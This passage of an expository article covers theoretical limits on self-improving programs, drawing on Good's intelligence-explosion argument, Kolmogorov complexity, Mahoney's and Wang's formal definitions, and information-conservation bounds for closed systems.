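# Formal Models and Theoretical Limits of Self-Improving Programs

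## Programs that rewrite themselves and how their information is measured

A self-improving program produces a successor, either a modified version of itself or a separate program, that performs better by some stated criterion. Since the 1960s, people have argued that such a program, once good enough at design, could keep improving with no clear end. Work in a separate literature uses information theory and the theory of computation to try to prove that such programs would gain very little.

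### Good's feedback argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good had already described the same "explosion" in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. The argument doesn't depend on Good's 1965 prediction, which proved wrong, that someone would more probably than not build the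 machine before the century ended.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe the feedback in this argument as second-order. Each machine must be better than the last and also better at making the next one. A process with this property is called recursive self-improvement.

Suppose A is the best machine that people can design, and A designs machines better than people do. Then A's best design, B, should be better than A. By the same reasoning, B's best design, C, should be better than B, and so on. This argument doesn't determine how large each improvement is. If A scores 1 on some scale, B scores 1.5, C scores 1.75, and each later gain is half the one before, the scores keep rising but never pass 2. The argument also assumes that there is always a better design to find. A program is a finite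 string of bits, and mathematicians can prove things about all such strings, including those nobody has written yet, so it makes sense to look for theorems about how far self-improvement can go, as well as for engineering obstacles.

Some of the early writing already used the idea of complexity. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann thought that this process degenerates below a critical size, but that above it each automaton can produce others more complex than itself. Whether that is possible depends on what "complex" means, and an exact measure of complexity appeared around the same time as Good's paper.

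### A small example

Programs that work on other programs are common. An optimiser, for instance, reads source code and writes a version that does the same job with less work. An optimiser has source code too, so it can read its own. Suppose that code looks roughly as follows.

```
text = read(input)
i = 0
while i < length(text):
    if a loop at position i keeps recomputing a fixed value, mark it
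    i = i + 1
write(text, with each marked computation moved in front of its loop)
```

The instruction `length(text)` counts the characters one by one, and the loop repeats the count on every pass although the text never changes. That is just the kind of waste this program removes. Give the program its own text as input, and the output is a successor whose middle lines have changed:

```
n = length(text)
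while i < n:
```

The original program takes about a million counting steps on a 1,000-character file, and the successor takes a thousand. Both programs produce the same output for any given input. When the successor runs on its own text, there is no wasteful loop left to remove, so it outputs the text unchanged. The successor is therefore a fixed point, a program that its own improvement procedure does not alter. Yampolskiy expects real optimisers to behave similarly, gaining perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing.

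This is self-improvement, but it isn't recursive in the second-order sense, because the successor finds the same improvements as the original, only sooner. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a more ambitious system, in which an agent built on a language model edits the code around the model and benchmark tests measure the result. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change. The paper reports gains on some tasks, along with apparent limits to what rewriting the surrounding code alone can do.

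### Kolmogorov complexity

A million-bit string of zeros is as long as one that records a million tosses of a fair coin, but it is much easier to describe. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure this difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts.

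For the string of a million zeros, a program that prints "0" 1,000,000 times is enough. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits in binary, and about ten more bits mark where the number ends. K is therefore at most about 30 bits plus the fixed length of the printing instruction. Doubling the string's length would raise this bound by only about one bit.

One program for the coin-flip string quotes the whole string and prints it. That program is slightly over a million bits long, and a much shorter one almost certainly doesn't exist. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain the counting proof in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a complexity below n − k. With k = 20, the chance that a million fair tosses give a string of complexity below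 999,980 is less than one in a million.

Most strings that people care about fall somewhere in between. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten have a complexity of roughly 469,000 bits, because the bias allows some compression. The first million binary digits of π look random, but their complexity is tiny because a short program computes them.

Under this measure, a whole can be far less complex than its parts, which differs from the everyday sense of "complex" and matters a good deal for self-improvement. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that outputs the entire history of the universe by running the laws of physics. This program might need only 500 bits, but one that outputs the Earth alone would need vastly more, because it must also specify where in the universe to look. Similarly, a short loop can list every million-bit string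 in order, although nearly every string on the list has a complexity close to a million bits.

A related quantity is conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If we flip every bit of the coin-flip string, the result still has a complexity of about a million bits, but its conditional complexity given the original string is very small. The same is true of the optimiser's successor given the original optimiser, because "run this on its own text" describes the successor completely.

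### The universal machine and the additive constant

"Shortest program" means nothing until someone fixes a language. The theory uses a universal machine, one that can imitate any other machine when it receives a description of that machine as part of its input. An ordinary computer would qualify if its memory were unlimited. Call the chosen machine U. Then

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

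In the version that Grünwald and Vitányi use, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine needs no separate marker for the end of a program. The all-zeros program needs its ten extra bits to meet this condition.

The complexity of a string x depends on the choice of universal machine, but only within limits. Suppose the shortest Java program for x is 5,000 bits long. A fixed translator, written in LISP, turns any Java program into LISP, so the LISP complexity of x is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. For any two universal languages, the two complexities of x therefore differ by at most a constant C, which is the same for every x.

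The constant C can be large. Someone could design a language in which a single letter prints one particular string of a million coin flips. A translator from that language into LISP would have to contain the string, so C would be around a million bits. A claim about how complexity grows with string length is therefore much more meaningful than a claim that one particular string has a complexity of exactly 40. Likewise, a difference of a few hundred bits between a program and its successor may be an artefact of the language.

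### Why no program can compute K

Suppose, for contradiction, that some program computed K for every string. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument above. If the enlarged program is 10,000 bits long, then the string it prints has complexity at most 10,000, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least a million. The assumed program therefore can't exist. The same argument rules out longer programs, because raising the target from a million to any number m adds only about 2 log m bits.

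Upper bounds on a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, are easy to find. One is the length of the string after compression with a standard tool such as gzip, plus the length of the decompressor. Searching through more and more programs gives estimates that fall towards the true value, but in general no method can tell when an estimate has reached it. A self-improving program therefore has no general way to measure the complexity of its successors. Theorems about K can still constrain the program, because a bound can hold for a quantity that nobody can compute.

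### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. Claude Shannon's older theory, from 1948, applies to random sources, and its basic quantity is entropy, H(X), the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome of X. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

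I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is the report of a witness who is right nine times in ten, then I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits. A perfect witness would supply the full bit, and one who guesses would supply none.

Now let something process Y to give Z. The notation X → Y → Z means that Z depends on X only through Y. The data-processing inequality states that in any such chain

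I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate can't add information about the plate that wasn't in the photograph. Random processing can't add any either. If a second witness, as unreliable as the first, hears only the first one's report and repeats it, the information drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

Leonid Levin proved a version of the data processing inequality for single strings, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) compares with Shannon's. In Levin's version, the information that x holds about y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), up to a constant, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Processing x with a program f can raise this quantity by at most K(f) plus a constant, so any apparent gain must come from the text of f. Coin flips are unlikely to add much information, since the probability that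 they add d bits shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ.

In self-improvement, X could be some fact about the world, Y a program's training data, and Z a successor trained only on what the program produces from Y. The data processing inequality then implies that the successor can't hold more information about X than the data did. The successor might still be much quicker to use, just as a sharpened photograph is easier to read, but the inequality doesn't measure that improvement.

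### Closed systems

Both measures give the tightest limits for a closed system, which in the strict sense is a program that receives no input after it starts. This rules out new data, answers from users, outside edits to the code and random bits from a physical device. The program may still use a pseudo-random generator, because the seed determines the generator's whole output. The starting text therefore determines everything that happens later. The optimiser above is not closed because it reads a file, but a program that stores the optimiser's text, applies the optimiser to it and repeats this with each new version is closed.

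A system can be closed in this sense no matter how much information it starts with. For example, a language model trained on a large part of the written web and then cut off from outside input is a closed system.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, defines a closed system as one with neither inputs nor outputs. The system contains an agent that has both, and an observer outside the system judges the agent's performance. The observer's judgments can't enter the system, so the agent must learn from internal proxies such as a reward function. Schaul's example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs in a system that also contains a proof checker and a collection of conjectures. The observer checks only whether the agent produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time.

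In a mailing-list message, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for something stricter, a simulation in which agents improve with no outside information and no outside fitness function. That rules out an evolutionary program whose author chose the scoring rule, although the program would count as closed in the strict sense if its text contained the rule from the start. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) models systems that are "closed-loop" in a looser sense, since their feedback can draw on an external source of information, such as an experimental measurement. A theorem about closed systems in the strict sense does not cover them.

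### Where the positions divide

The pessimistic argument that uses these definitions most directly is that a closed program's successors gain almost no Kolmogorov complexity, however long it runs. Other pessimists argue from problems that no program can solve, or that none can solve in a reasonable time. Some cite diminishing returns or the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. One reply is that computation adds value without adding information. Logical depth is meant to measure that value by counting running time as well as program length. Another reply is that improvement needs an outside standard of correctness, such as a proof checker, but not outside data.

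Much of the disagreement is over whether "better" means having more information, computing faster, or scoring higher on a stated test. Zenil and colleagues point out that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, as the optimiser illustrates. Its successor has gained almost no information, but it takes a thousandth as many steps to do the counting on a file of 1,000 characters. The two programs tie on a test that checks only the output, unless the test has a time limit that the original can't meet.

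## How self-improvement has been defined and classified

An early formal definition of recursive self-improvement grew out of a request that Mahoney posted in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. Mahoney asked for a model in which agents improve without outside information or an outside fitness function. If nobody could build one even for agents far below human level, Mahoney saw little reason to believe that people were about to achieve such self-improvement themselves.

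The discussion soon turned to who judges the improvement. One proposal had agents with an artificial handicap remove it from their offspring. Mahoney (2008) replied that this counts as self-improvement only if the handicapped parents can tell that the handicap is gone. The offspring also can't do better than the original agents did without the handicap. Mahoney wanted the parent alone to decide which of its children are fitter.

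A parent agent might test a child more intelligent than itself with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In Mahoney's example, an agent plays chess against a randomly altered copy of itself, and the loser is deleted. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but improvement stops once the agents have solved chess. Factoring ever larger numbers has no such limit. However, nobody has proved that factoring, or any other problem with quickly checked answers, is hard, so passing only shows that an agent is better than everyone who tried before and failed. Many instances of supposedly hard problems are also easy. For example, finding numbers in a set that add up to zero is thought to be hard in general, but it is trivial for {−1, 1, 2, …, n}. Mahoney thought that choosing hard instances takes as much intelligence as solving them.

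### Mahoney's definitions

By September Mahoney had drafted a paper with formal definitions, which Yampolskiy reproduces. A goal is a function G that assigns a real number, the score, to every natural number. P(t) is the number that program P outputs when it receives t as input and has t steps to run, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. P has goal G at time t if two conditions hold:

G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for some t′ > t, and

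G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every t′ > t.

P has the goal outright if, for every t beyond some point C, extra time never lowers the score and always raises it eventually. A program that already plays perfect chess has no goal in this sense, since extra time can't raise its score.

Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats some of these definitions and illustrates them with a program that looks for large primes. Let G(x) be x if x is prime and 0 otherwise. Suppose P checks each candidate by dividing it by every smaller number, while Q divides only by numbers up to the candidate's square root. To confirm that 1,000,003 is prime, P needs about a million divisions and Q about a thousand. Given the same large t, Q outputs a larger prime.

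A program Q improves on a program P with respect to a goal G if both have goal G, Q scores higher than P at some time t, and P never scores higher than Q after t. Yampolskiy prints the last condition with P and Q swapped, which makes it contradict the condition before it. The printed notation also leaves unclear whether P may temporarily retake the lead. If it may, two programs that keep overtaking each other forever would each improve on the other, so the stricter reading, in which P never retakes the lead, makes more sense.

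An improving sequence is an infinite list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney also lets programs accept the special input −1, for which they output a program instead of a number. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives the final definition: P₁ is recursively self-improving with respect to G if Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i and the resulting sequence is improving.

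### Why the definition is easy to satisfy

Mahoney wrote a program that satisfies the definition and called it "rather trivial". If the goal G is the identity function, G(x) = x, then a larger number is a better output, and the following program qualifies.

```
n = 1
on input -1: print this program with n + 1 in place of n
on input t:  print n × t
```

A program can contain all it needs to print its own text, so it can carry out the first instruction. The successor prints 2t where the original prints t, the next prints 3t, and so on without end. Each version improves on the last, but none is better at producing the next. The definition has no second-order condition like the one in Good's argument. McCabe (2008) quotes a similar construction by another list member, Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and raises a model number stored in its memory.

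A program that never rewrites itself can eventually beat every member of this sequence. If it prints t × t on input t, it is ahead of the nth member whenever t exceeds n. In a message quoted by Denis (2008), another contributor to the list, Mahoney conceded that under these definitions, recursive self-improvement is no different from a simple program with a goal. Denis had argued that program and data are the same kind of thing on a universal machine. A program that overwrites C cells of its own text gains at most a constant C cells of working space. Denis compared this to the recursive solution of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the list of pending moves keeps changing and can look like a program rewriting itself, although the program stays the same.

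Mahoney then tried to describe a better definition, which would count books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers as self-improvement, but not machine learning, human education, evolution or economic development. Self-improvement was meant to require that the agents know the goal, can test their own progress towards it, and use only information available at the start. Education is excluded because a teacher and a student have different goals, and evolution because it favours reproduction whatever the animals want. The computer-design example fits badly, though, since engineers learn a great deal from testing physical chips.

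Under these definitions, Mahoney could show that the Kolmogorov complexity of Pₙ grows no faster than log n, because P₁ and the number n determine Pₙ completely. But the definitions can't express diminishing returns, because they depend only on which of two scores is higher. Proving that self-improvement slows down requires a definition in which the size of each gain matters. For example, if G(x) = x is replaced with G(x) = 1 − 1/(x + 1), the counting program still qualifies and produces the same sequence of successors, even though its scores then approach 1 without reaching it.

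### Yampolskiy's levels

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels, based partly on the size and kind of change. Each level is a subset of the one before it. Self-modification alone changes a program's code without making the program better. Virus writers use it to evade detection software, and companies use it to make their code hard to copy. Self-improvement, or weak self-improvement, makes the program perform better but seldom turns the underlying algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. Examples include genetic algorithms and the optimiser that speeds up its own loop. In recursive or strong self-improvement, each version is better than the original at optimising future versions, and the system can replace its whole approach several times.

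Adding hardware alone doesn't make a system's self-improvement recursive. A program that buys more of the memory it already uses will probably run better, but it is no better at improving itself. Designing a faster type of memory would count as recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy also points out that little of the original code may be left after several rewrites, which makes it doubtful that the system is improving "itself". It is more accurate to say that it builds another system that pursues the same goals better.

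Yampolskiy goes further and describes true recursive self-improvement as free of diminishing returns, with gains that grow over time. This makes a disputed prediction part of the definition. A proof that every self-improving program's gains eventually shrink would show that recursive self-improvement is impossible under Yampolskiy's definition, but not under Mahoney's, which the counting program would still meet.

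The boundary of the recursive level is also unclear in practice. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working example, but it also credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it, beginning with a 1987 thesis in which genetic programming evolves better methods of genetic programming. It also mentions a neural network, built by Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter in 2001, that learned an excellent learning algorithm for quadratic functions. Whether these systems count as recursive depends on how much a program must increase its ability to improve itself, and in how many domains.

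### Further distinctions, and a proof that depends on one

Yampolskiy also classifies recursive systems by whether they can make one fundamental improvement, many, or an unlimited number. Nobody knows whether an unlimited number is possible.

Self-improving systems also differ in how they find improvements. A brute-force system checks all possible source code up to some length and picks a program that it can prove to be better. It will find a provably better program if one exists within the length limit, but there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits is only about two lines of text. The alternative is a system with enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy considers the field's fundamental open problem to be whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself. A theorem about how much computation exhaustive search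 needs has little bearing on a system that designs its replacement, unless someone also shows that design can't do better than search.

Self-improvement is direct when the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect when it works with people or other programs. Human programmers who use ever better software tools to write ever better AI are a limited case of indirect self-improvement. Yampolskiy hesitates to call this self-improvement, because the programmers don't get better. The distinction between direct and indirect matters for information-theoretic limits, because a person who suggests a change adds information that wasn't in the original program.

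A system may also need a part that never changes, such as its encoded goals or the module that checks proposed rewrites. Yampolskiy leaves open whether such a core is necessary. A fixed core makes it easier to ensure that later versions work on the same problem as the first, but it also prevents the system from correcting faults in the core.

Yampolskiy presents one argument as a possible formal proof that self-improvement is impossible, and it shows how much depends on wording. Suppose a program R can't solve some problem X, but then modifies itself and solves X. R made the modification, so it was part of R's way of solving X, which means that R could solve X all along. This contradicts the assumption, so R can't have made such a modification. Mahoney's first message contains an informal version of the argument, in which an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent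 would already be that intelligent.

The proof works if "R can't solve X" means that R never outputs a solution, however long it runs and however it modifies itself. But this reading describes a program by everything it will ever do, so the proof also rules out every other kind of progress, including ordinary calculation. If "R can't solve X" means that R in its present form can't solve X within an hour, there is no contradiction, because R might spend a week writing a successor that solves X in a minute. Recursive self-improvement is therefore easier to study in a model that counts computation steps.

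### Wang's model

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) offers a formal model of self-improvement. It uses a finite set of programs, each of which outputs programs from the same set. Wang ignores how the programs work inside and describes each one only by the probabilities with which it outputs the others. A score function ranks the programs, and lower scores are better. The system starts with one program, which generates another. If the new program has a lower score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the current program tries again. The process is a Markov chain, meaning a random process in which what happens next depends only on the current state, here the current program.

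Wang's example has four programs, and p₁ is the target. Each row of the table gives one program's probabilities of outputting each of the four, followed by its score.

| Current program | Outputs p₁ | Outputs p₂ | Outputs p₃ | Outputs p₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

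The score is the expected number of steps from a program to the target. This seems circular, because the number of steps depends on which replacements the system accepts, and the system accepts replacements according to the score. Wang avoids the circularity by working backwards from the target, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes.

At first, p₁ has a score of 0 and every other program has a score of infinity, so the system accepts only p₁. It succeeds with probability 3/4 from p₂ and 1/4 from p₃, which takes an average of 4/3 steps and 4 steps respectively. It never succeeds from p₄. Since p₂ has the lowest expected time, its score becomes 4/3.

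The system can now also accept p₂ as a stepping stone. Let E be the expected time from p₃. One step always passes. With probability 1/4 it leads to the target, with probability 1/4 it leads to p₂ and 4/3 further steps, and with probability 1/2 nothing changes:

E = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½ × E,

which gives E = 8/3. For p₄ the same calculation gives about 3.06, so p₃ comes next, with a score of 8/3. The last program, p₄, never outputs p₃, so its expected time stays at 3.06.

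The stepping stone cuts the expected time from p₃ from 4 steps to 2.67. Although p₄ can't produce the target, it scores only slightly worse than p₃ because it often produces p₂, which is good at producing the target. In this respect Wang's definition is closer to Good's argument than Mahoney's is, because under Wang's definition a program is better exactly when it leads to the target sooner through its successors. If every new program replaced its parent regardless of score, the expected time from p₃ would be about 3.09 steps, so the evaluator (whatever scores the proposed changes) saves less than half a step in this small example.

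Wang then simulated sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The first program outputs every program with equal probability. Each of the others outputs a random selection of 10 to 100 programs, with random weights. Wang repeated the experiment ten times for each set size and calculated the expected number of steps from the first program to the target. Doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps, so the number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs (a straight-line fit gave an R² of 0.983). In the largest set, the first program would need about a million attempts to output the target directly. Wang also ran the process 100 times on one set of that size, and it reached the target every time.

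The way the simulation connects its programs helps explain this speed. Each program has 55 possible outputs on average, so about 55 programs can produce the best one directly, about 3,000 can produce one of those 55, and about 166,000 can produce one of those 3,000. Most of a million programs are therefore about four replacements from the best one. Real programs may not be connected this way. A poor program may be able to reach a much better one only through a long series of small changes, or not at all.

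The score is a bigger assumption, because Wang acknowledges that calculating it in advance takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. With a million programs and 55 possible outputs each, the calculation covers about 58 million possible transitions. It also starts from the target, so someone must already know which program is best. The logarithmic time is therefore how long self-improvement takes once a perfect evaluator exists. Wang suggests that a practical system could judge programs by how well they do on design tasks with checkable results, but leaves open what happens when those scores are noisy or biased.

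The programs also never learn from failure. In *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, a course page on the same model, Wang assumes that a program's outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so a program that has produced a thousand bad successors is as likely as before to produce another. Memory could make the process faster, but describing each program would then take more than a single row of fixed probabilities.

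The two formal models are nearly opposites. Mahoney requires an infinite sequence with no best program, whereas Wang's system selects from a finite set and stops improving at p₁, a fixed point. Wang's programs also depend on an externally supplied score, which Mahoney's original question excluded. A limit on search time makes sense in Wang's model but has no counterpart in Mahoney's. A bound on the complexity of the nth successor is of little interest in Wang's model because the programs come from a fixed finite list.

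### A survey of 1,250 papers

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has loosened as work on AI systems that help build AI has grown. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models, while others reserve it for strong feedback. One useful line of code from a model is enough to meet the first definition, but the second involves a claim about how fast progress will be.

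*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Licheng Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Under its broad definition, self-improvement occurs when a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with some evaluator defining "better". A chatbot that corrects its own draft therefore counts, even though the chatbot itself doesn't change.

Their first axis is what the system improves.

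| What improves | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 393 | 74% |
| The model, through training | 340 | 69% |
| The evaluator | 318 | 82% |
| The research process | 139 | 76% |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 | 57% |

The behaviour-in-use category includes systems that revise their answers and agents that edit the code around a model whose weights stay fixed. The training category covers methods such as STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, keeps the attempts that end in a correct answer, and trains on them. Work on the evaluator is meant to produce better judges, tests and scoring guides. The research category includes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms and has found faster code for the company's AI infrastructure.

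The other axis is who validates the improvement. In what the survey calls a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews every change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. "Closed" again has the looser sense here, since the system can still run experiments and collect new data from the web. Nearly all the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group.

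The counts are a poor guide to the relative size of these areas. Chen and colleagues first collected 871 papers with searches on seven topics, then added 379 on topics that the first searches had covered thinly, including evaluators. The number of papers on evaluators is therefore large partly because the team searched for them specifically. About 54 of the added papers were only marginally relevant but remain in the totals. The searches had caps that favoured recent papers on busy topics, and one person did all the classification and correction, with the help of automatic rules. Work inside AI companies appears only if the companies publish it, so the survey may miss the most advanced systems.

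Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external evaluator, while an open-ended one also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed external standard. The survey classifies nearly all current work as bounded. It places the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators change together, near the boundary.

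The older definitions fall on both sides of the distinction between bounded and open-ended self-improvement. Wang's system is bounded because the way it scores programs never changes, although each program it accepts is better at reaching the target through its successors. Mahoney's original question was about parent programs that judge their own children, which is much closer to open-ended self-improvement.

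A fixed evaluator isn't enough to guarantee that bounded refinement converges, though Chen and colleagues describe it as convergent. For example, if a fixed rule scores a program by the largest prime it finds, the score can always rise because there is always a larger prime. Convergence needs a further assumption, such as a ceiling on the score, as in chess, or a finite set of programs to choose from, as in Wang's model.

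## The case that a closed program gains almost no information

Mahoney's first message to SL4 listed four arguments against recursive self-improvement. One was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. Yampolskiy reports the same claim, along with a comparison of producing more intelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. If the claim were true and a better program always had to be more complex, no program could write a successor better than itself.

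Mahoney's claim is false as stated. In the exchange that McCabe quotes, Peter de Blanc refuted it with the machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in its memory. This machine has infinitely many distinct descendants, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so at some point a machine no more complex than the first must output one that is more complex than the first. McCabe replied with a slightly weaker but correct theorem, which states that the complexity of a computable function's output is at most the complexity of the function plus that of its input, plus a small constant. This still leaves very little room for complexity to grow along a line of successors.

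### The bound on the nth successor

Suppose a closed program P₁ outputs a successor P₂, P₂ outputs P₃, and so on. No outside information enters, so the text of P₁ and the number n determine Pₙ. The following program prints Pₙ.

```
run the shortest program for P₁, and call the result Q
run the shortest program for n
repeat n − 1 times: run Q, and let its successor take the place of Q
print Q
```

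The two stored programs take up K(P₁) and K(n) bits and need no marker between them. The instructions around them have a fixed length c, whatever P₁ and n are. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

The proof requires only that every version finishes producing its successor. The bound holds however capable the versions are, even if they test thousands of candidates, use a pseudo-random generator or redesign themselves from scratch.

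A standard code uses about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits to write any number n and mark where it ends. For n = 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, this comes to 40 + 10.6 + 1, or roughly 50 bits. A closed program that produced one successor every second would need 35,000 years to reach that generation. Its latest version would have gained at most about 50 bits (enough for six letters of plain text), apart from the constant c. Another 35,000 years would raise the limit by about one bit. A gain of 1,000 bits would take about 10²⁹⁵ generations.

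The logarithm is only an upper bound on K(n), and K(n) is much smaller for some numbers. For example, a program can produce 2⁴⁰ by storing 40 in about 12 bits and raising 2 to that power, so the limit at generation 2⁴⁰ is tighter than at most generations near it. Such numbers are rare. By the same counting argument as for strings, fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2⁴⁰ have a complexity below 30 bits.

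The proof uses one short loop to produce every generation, and only the number of passes changes. This gives a much stronger result than adding up the gains one generation at a time. Each successor can be more complex than its parent by some constant, say 200 bits, so that method would only limit the total gain to 200 trillion bits after a trillion generations.

Yampolskiy's summary of Mahoney's result omits the K(P₁) term and gives the complexity of Pₙ as at most on the order of log n. This is correct as a statement about growth, since K(P₁) stays the same while n increases, but it can suggest that every later program is simple. The bound limits only how much complexity the later programs gain over P₁, so if P₁ has a complexity of eight million bits, about a megabyte, its successors may too.

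*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) restates the result for the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Given the system's history up to the nth rewrite, the next version adds at most on the order of log n bits of information. The paper contrasts this with systems whose successors no fixed program could compute from their history, and assumes that such novelty keeps arriving. A closed system can't satisfy that assumption, because it is itself a fixed program that computes its successors. A Gödel machine's rewrites may still be useful, but anyone with the original machine and enough time could work them out.

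### The extra bits record the time

A program might seem to escape the bound by leaving its code alone and storing what it learns in a database. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove a version that covers this case. They consider any system with a computable rule S and a starting state M₀, and write Mₜ for its complete state after t steps, so that

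K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + a constant.

The state includes all of the system's memory. If the system is a population of competing programs, the state includes every program. A machine that takes 10¹⁸ steps a second for a billion years takes about 3 × 10³⁴ steps, and the code above encodes any number of that size in fewer than 130 bits.

They also prove a bound in the other direction for a system that never repeats a state. Given Mₜ, a short program can run the system from the start until Mₜ appears and count the steps, which gives t. The complexities of the state and the step number therefore differ by at most a constant that depends on the system and its starting state, but not on t. For a large program this constant is far more than 130 bits, so the theorem doesn't determine whether complexity rises or falls over any realistic running time. The proof is more informative, because it shows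 that anyone with the original system can use a short program to convert the state to the step number and back. The only new information in the state is therefore how long the system has been running.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also define when a system is adapted to its environment. If E is a complete description of the environment, the system is ε-adapted when K(E|Mₜ) ≤ ε, meaning that producing E from the system's state Mₜ takes at most ε more bits. In their general model, the rule can take E as an input. A closed system has no such input, so the bound implies that it can't adapt to an environment much more complex than itself. If E has a complexity of a billion bits and the system starts with eight million, then after a billion years, describing E would still take about 992 million bits that the system doesn't have.

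A program that prints every string in order eventually prints E, but the number of the step at which it does so has about as many bits as E. To stop the program at that step, a person would already need to know everything that E contains. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues regard such success as trivial and require a properly adapted system to stay adapted from some point on.

### Levin's conservation results

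This changes if the program can toss coins. Adding a million coin flips to its successor almost certainly raises K by nearly a million bits, but that isn't an improvement. The argument for pessimism therefore needs a measure that random bits can't inflate, such as the mutual information between single strings, I(x:y), which measures only the information that x holds about a particular target y.

The target could be the human genome, next year's weather or the contents of a locked safe. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, proves that neither computation nor randomness can be expected to raise this quantity. Levin's comparison is that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion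 of mutual information of 1974*, states the results in a clearer modern form. For computation, any algorithm A has a constant c such that, for all x and y,

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c.

The proof uses the fact that, up to a constant, a pair of strings holds at least as much information about y as either string alone. A program can compute A(x) from x, so the pair (x, A(x)) holds the same amount of information about y as x does, and A(x) alone can't hold more than x. If A is the loop that runs through n generations, the extra term is K(n) plus a constant, as in the bound on complexity.

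For randomness, suppose a process draws a string z at random, from probabilities that a program can compute from x. Vereshchagin's second inequality concerns what x and z together hold about y:

the average of 2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y) is at most 2^(I(x:y) + c),

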